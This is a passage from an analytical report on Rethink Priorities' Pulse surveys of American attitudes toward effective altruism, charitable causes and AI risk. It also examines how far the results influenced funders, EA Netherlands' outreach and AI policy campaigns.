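At the end of the survey, people who had not heard of EA read a short description of it and rated how they felt. This gives a much larger sample, but it measures the appeal of the description.

| Reaction | Wave 1 | Wave 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 64% | 57% |
| Neutral | 27% | 36% |
| Negative | 9% | 7% |

Positive answers fell by seven points, but negative answers also fell, so EA did not gain opponents. Jamie E and Moss call the shift very small but statistically detectable. Positive reactions fell from 59% to 50% among Republicans and from 73% to 67% among Democrats. They also fell more than average among older people and those with less education. The shift could be a real change in mood after the election or just a difference in how respondents were recruited.

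The description emphasizes aspects of EA that few people would object to. It portrays effective altruists as people who carefully work out how to do the most good and then act on it, for example by comparing what charities achieve per dollar. It names global poverty, factory farming and risks to the long-term future as the main causes, but includes no request that people move money away from a charity they already care about. People can approve of cost-effectiveness in general and still reject what effective altruists conclude from it.

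Pulse shows how far general goodwill can be from agreement with a demanding request. Half of the Wave 1 respondents rated the statement about giving 10% of income to help people in poor countries, which argued that most Americans are rich by world standards. More disagreed than agreed, and strong disagreement was over three times as common as strong agreement. The statement was more forceful than the pledges that EA organisations promote, so the responses don't measure support for those pledges.

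Experiments on wording give another reason for caution about the 57% figure. For *Testing Framings of EA and Longtermism* (2024), Rethink Priorities showed about 2,100 US adults a set of terms, their descriptions, or both. "Effective altruism" was less popular alone than with a description, mostly because more people were neutral about the bare term. "Positive action", a vague label included for comparison, did about equally well with or without an explanation. Moss (2025) reports in *Framing EA* that taglines about "doing the most good" won considerably more support than matching taglines about "doing good better". If a few words matter that much, the 57% measures support for EA as one paragraph described it, not for EA in general.

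Comparisons between groups are more useful, because everyone read the same text. Women, Black adults and Hispanic adults reacted more favourably than average in Wave 2 but were less likely to have heard of EA. Jamie E and Moss suggest that outreach may be missing receptive people, though they add that these groups might like other altruistic movements even more.

### Ten charitable causes

Pulse also measures how the public sees the problems effective altruists work on, without mentioning EA. In Wave 2, Rethink Priorities randomly assigned 2,773 people to rate how important ten causes were and 2,835 people to rate how much they supported donations to the same ten. People may consider a problem important without thinking charity is the answer, and the separate questions allow for this.

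Cancer research scored highest for both importance (8.9 out of 10) and donations (2.4 on a scale from −3 to +3). Mental health was second on both, at 8.6 and 2.2. Civil rights and nuclear weapons followed in importance at 8.3 each, and global health and development was in the middle. Pandemic preparedness, existential risk, AI risk, climate change and farmed animal welfare made up the lower half. For donations, AI risk and nuclear weapons tied for last at 1.1.

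None of these causes was unpopular. Even the lowest importance rating, shared by climate change and farmed animal welfare, was 7.4. But respondents didn't have to divide a budget among the causes, so they could rate all of them highly. The order of the causes, in which AI risk was low, is therefore more informative than the positive scores.

Some published comparisons sound stronger than they are. *Pulse 2024 public attitudes towards charitable cause areas* estimates that 69% of adults would support donations to cancer research more than donations to global health. This figure is a probability of superiority, so it includes half of the people who rated the two causes equally. If 30% of people did so, only 54% would have preferred cancer research.

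Some ratings differed greatly by party. In Wave 1, Democrats rated the importance of climate change at 8.7 on average and Republicans at 5.8, which explains its low overall position. There were also sizeable gaps for civil rights, farmed animal welfare and global health. Ratings of AI risk hardly differed by party, and neither did those of cancer research, which averaged between 8.9 and 9.0 in every party.

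Rethink Priorities suggests that AI safety policies could therefore attract support from both parties. That is plausible, but the ratings are weak evidence for it, because people who agree that a problem matters can still disagree about regulation. AI was also not yet a major partisan issue when the survey took place, so the ratings may not stay similar if the parties adopt opposing positions.

Support for donating to a cause closely matched its perceived importance, except for nuclear weapons, which ranked higher for importance than for donations. Rethink Priorities suspects that people don't know of any way for a donor to help, although some philanthropic organisations do work on nuclear risk. People may also see the problem as a job for governments. Pulse included no question about the reasons. AI risk was in the lower half for both importance and support for donations.

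The ratings changed little between the waves, despite the 2024 election and the cuts to USAID, and no cause had a reliable change on either measure. The order of importance changed only in that civil rights narrowly overtook nuclear weapons for third place. Ratings of global health and development fell the most, by 0.25 points among Republicans and 0.11 among Independents, but the overall decline was not statistically significant. Wave 2 began weeks after the cuts, too early to detect a slower shift.

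These ratings depend on how each cause was described. In one of the 2024 wording experiments, people quite liked reducing the suffering of animals in factory farms and promoting alternatives. When the description instead mentioned ending factory farming and campaigning against eating animal products, the cause became one of the least popular. The wording made little difference for climate change and pandemic preparedness.

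Pulse's high rating for mental health is an example of this. A reader asked whether it might mean that some donors who don't give to global health would pay for mental health care in poor countries. Jamie E replied that the description had mentioned improving access to care in the United States. Respondents were therefore comparing a problem at home with health problems abroad, so the gap between the ratings may reflect where the help goes as much as what it is for. Jamie E suggested that a later wave could ask separately about mental health care at home and in poorer countries.

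## How the results were used

Moss and Jamie E planned Pulse mainly for EA organisations and their decision-makers. Moss had been in touch with some of the main groups before the 2022 announcement, and the team gave everyone else a month to send requests. Questions had to be short and simple. Anyone who wanted respondents to read a long text, watch a video or take part in a complicated experiment would need a separate survey.

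Moss couldn't say how much would become public, because some of the requested questions might be confidential. This makes it hard to trace what the survey led to. A funder could have requested a question, received the answer and changed a grant without anyone else hearing about it.

Alexander Saeri, commenting on the announcement, thought the choice of users would matter a great deal. State policymakers had worked closely with the team behind Saeri's Australian COVID-19 survey, and in Saeri's experience, having them help design it was crucial to its influence on decisions. Charities and funders helped design Pulse, so if it influenced any decisions, they were most likely theirs.

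### Publicity for the AI findings

Rethink Priorities was seeking press attention for its AI polling before Pulse began. Its press release of September 28, 2023, *New surveys find that most Americans support AI regulation*, summarised the April and June polls and the follow-up on why some people rejected the CAIS statement.

The release's headline was broader than the evidence, because the 70% in favour of regulation had been asked about a federal agency modelled on the FDA, while the release mentioned only whether AI should be regulated. Further down, Rethink Priorities included results that campaigners would be less keen to quote, such as the low level of daily worry about AI. It also broke down objections to the CAIS statement by age. Among people who disagreed with the statement, 43% of younger people and 28% of older people said other problems mattered more, and many objectors mentioned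 climate change. Ranking AI alongside other global dangers may therefore irritate young sceptics in particular.

Rethink Priorities published the Pulse results on its website and on the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site. Jamie E and Moss posted the Wave 1 findings on AI on November 27, 2024, ten weeks after fieldwork ended. The Wave 2 findings followed on September 12, 2025, more than four months after fieldwork. These delays hardly matter for tracking slow trends, but they make the public reports of little use to an organisation deciding how to respond to this month's news.

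Forum readers' votes gave the 2022 announcement a score of 165, compared with 62 for the Wave 1 report on AI and 47 for the Wave 2 one. Votes are a crude measure of interest, but the announcement seems to have interested more people than the reports did.

For the organisation's research digest, Jacomassi summarised the Wave 2 results on charitable causes and suggested that grantmakers could use them to see which causes needed more public support, EA groups to see how far their priorities were from the public's, and policymakers to look for messages that work with supporters of both parties.

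### Can AI safety win support from both parties?

After Wave 1, Rethink Priorities suggested that advocates develop communication strategies to win both parties' support for safety regulation, because Democrats and Republicans had rated AI risk similarly as a cause. In Wave 2, however, it found party gaps on Pulse's questions about worry and AI development, which are closer to politics than the cause ratings.

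None of these questions measured support for a particular bill. The April 2023 poll came closer, and it found a party gap in support for an FDA-like regulator but not in support for a pause.

Other pollsters' results support a weaker version of the advice. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025 and concluded that AI was not a polarised issue. But they found that trust in scientists to keep the public's interests in mind differed by party, which could matter for a law that leaves scientists to judge whether an AI system is safe.

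In Verasight's *March 2026 Variety Survey* (2026), 90% of 3,846 respondents wanted the government to regulate AI, with support across party lines. This total combines those who wanted "significant" regulation with those who wanted "some", and "some" could mean anything from a labelling rule to a licensing system.

The parties have since moved apart in their concern about AI. In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction. James Herbert, co-director of the national group EA Netherlands, wrote in a Forum comment that American polling after the resignation showed concern about AI at 80% among Democrats and 63% among Republicans. This was the first significant gap since June, and it appeared because Democrats had become more concerned while Republicans' level of concern had hardly changed.

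These figures are second-hand, but they illustrate the weakness of advice based on a 2024 survey. Most Republicans were still concerned, so a safety bill could find supporters in both parties. To find out whether a particular bill would, a pollster would have to tell respondents what it requires, what it costs and who is sponsoring it, and Pulse has no such question.

### Advice on outreach

Rethink Priorities also advised EA groups to find better ways of reaching women and Black adults, who were less likely to know of EA but no less receptive to its core ideas. It doubted that millions of Americans were ready to become highly engaged in EA, but hoped that more people would compare charities before giving, or think about impact when choosing a career. Pulse doesn't show whether people who liked the description of EA would come to an event or change where they donate, or how an organisation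 could best reach them.

The survey was more helpful in showing which arguments might fail. Organisations such as Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge 10% of their income, point out that many Americans are rich by world standards, but most respondents seem not to realise how rich they are. People with household incomes of $50,000 to $79,999 before tax thought, on average, that they earned more than 43% of the world's households. Giving What We Can's calculator puts a family of four with $50,000 after tax above about 83%.

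Rethink Priorities expected many people to be unmoved by learning where their income ranks in the world. People compare themselves with those around them, and a family can struggle with American prices even if its income is high by world standards. Half of the Wave 1 respondents estimated their relative income and the other half rated the 10% statement. No one answered both questions, so Pulse can't show whether correcting people's estimates would change their views of the pledge. An experiment could test this by telling some people their true position before asking about the pledge and comparing their answers with everyone else's.

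Most groups leaned against the 10% statement, whatever their income, but Democrats, Black respondents and people aged 18 to 24 were about evenly split. The split among Black respondents gives some support to the advice about reaching Black Americans, since it suggests they are open to a demanding request as well as to an attractive description.

Republicans gave lower ratings than Democrats on every measure related to effective giving. Rethink Priorities noted that previous research had not found Republicans less charitable, though they give more to religious causes, especially local congregations. It could not tell whether EA's causes clash with Republicans' values or whether a different presentation would help.

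Rethink Priorities also cited FTX in warning that a movement closely identified with one person cannot control what that person does. The survey's favourable figures offer limited reassurance, because an EA organisation may depend on a few hundred policymakers, journalists and donors, who could have a much worse opinion of EA without affecting the national average.

### Which decisions changed

In a comment on Rethink Priorities' 2025 report on charitable causes, Vasco Grilo, who often comments on the organisation's work, asked how Pulse had changed its decisions and those of funders. Jamie Elsey replied that each wave had included a handful of requests from funders or charities, who had given positive feedback on the information's value. The team relied partly on the funders' and charities' judgement of that value and had not tried to model it.

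Elsey thought the low awareness figures had surprised people in several organisations, including Rethink Priorities, and had come up in discussions of field building and communication. Elsey also hoped that decision-makers would gradually better understand how people outside EA think. Further polling might bring fewer surprises, but its results could become more useful as trends emerged.

Grilo thanked Elsey but still wanted to know about concrete decisions, and Elsey's reply didn't mention any. Positive feedback from people who requested a survey question is also weak evidence, because they already thought the answer would be useful.

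In Rethink Priorities' account of its own achievements, Davis and colleagues named users or decisions for several other projects in 2025. The Centre for Effective Altruism was using their models of movement building to guide its strategy for local groups, and their animal welfare research had helped funders allocate almost $10 million with more confidence. For Pulse, they reported only that the second wave had taken place, and said more generally that their survey work and other projects had produced practical insights. A shorter list of the year's highlights does not mention Pulse.

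Both documents were fundraising appeals, so Rethink Priorities had good reason to mention any decision it could publicly credit to Pulse. Neither document mentions one, which may be partly because some requests were confidential. Davis and colleagues were also developing a system to track the effects of the organisation's research, and planned to present results in 2026.

### The Dutch case

Another commenter gave Grilo the most specific answer, saying that Pulse's low awareness figures had prompted their organisation to commission research in the Netherlands to see whether awareness was similarly low there. The organisation had also moved some resources into targeted awareness-raising, because the figures suggested that too few people were hearing about EA.

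The commenter was almost certainly James Herbert, writing for EA Netherlands. Grilo addressed the commenter as James, Herbert was one of the organisation's two directors, and the organisation reported completing an awareness study in its review of 2025. The review does not mention Pulse, so the comment is the only evidence connecting the study to the survey.

EA Netherlands found that between 89,000 and 267,000 people in the Netherlands had heard of EA, or roughly 0.5% to 1.5% of a population of about 18 million. This is similar to the American result. Only about 750 people were actively involved, between 0.3% and 0.8% of those who had heard of it.

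Meanwhile, the awareness-raising had worked well. EA Netherlands spent €18,000 of its roughly €197,000 budget on marketing and communications, and hired an agency to advertise its introductory course. Applications rose from about 93 in all of 2024 to about 100 a quarter in 2025. The number of people completing the course rose from 36 to 87, and the share who had never engaged with EA's ideas before rose from 41% to 64%. However, participants became less likely to recommend the course.

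It is less clear how much of this Pulse caused. Herbert had already advertised for writing and social media services on September 19, 2024, three days after Wave 1 fieldwork ended and before the results were out, so Pulse can't have been the original reason EA Netherlands looked for marketing help. It may have encouraged the organization to spend more on outreach.

The Dutch research found that few of the people who knew of EA took part, so EA Netherlands concluded that reach was not yet its main constraint. It decided to keep up its outreach but put new resources into turning newcomers into committed members, mostly through more in-person activities. The low awareness figure had been a good reason to investigate, but it was not enough to identify where an organisation was losing people.

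### Campaigns, journalists and policy

Elsey had seen Pulse findings, especially those on AI, appear in wider discussions in formal and informal outlets, but gave no examples. Davis and colleagues list media outlets and EA organisations that cited any of Rethink Priorities' work in 2025, not just Pulse. They link the Associated Press coverage to a guide for donors on the US foreign aid cuts, and the Vox coverage to a forecast of how many farmed animals will be slaughtered. Neither is evidence that journalists used Pulse.

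A campaign can also cite a survey without using it to decide what to say. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) advises people who want to mobilise the public on AI to talk about familiar harms instead of extinction. In a test on 1,063 people, messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise the public, and messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group.

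Someone planning a campaign from Pulse alone might have chosen the opposite approach, since the statement about danger to humanity received the most agreement of the three in Wave 1. The results are compatible, because people can agree that something is dangerous without wanting to act on it. Pulse measured agreement, which is less useful for choosing a campaign message. Trippenbach and colleagues relied mainly on their own message tests and a survey in five countries, so their advice does not show Pulse influencing a campaign.

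There is no documented case of Pulse or the 2023 polls affecting a bill, a regulation or a government decision. Favourable polls might not be enough to change policy. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that when the public ranks an issue low, political elites and institutions largely determine what happens. In their June 2025 survey, people ranked AI below problems such as war and unemployment.

That may be changing. In the polling Herbert described, 43% of Americans said AI harms should be a top priority for government, up from 36% two weeks before Coxon resigned.
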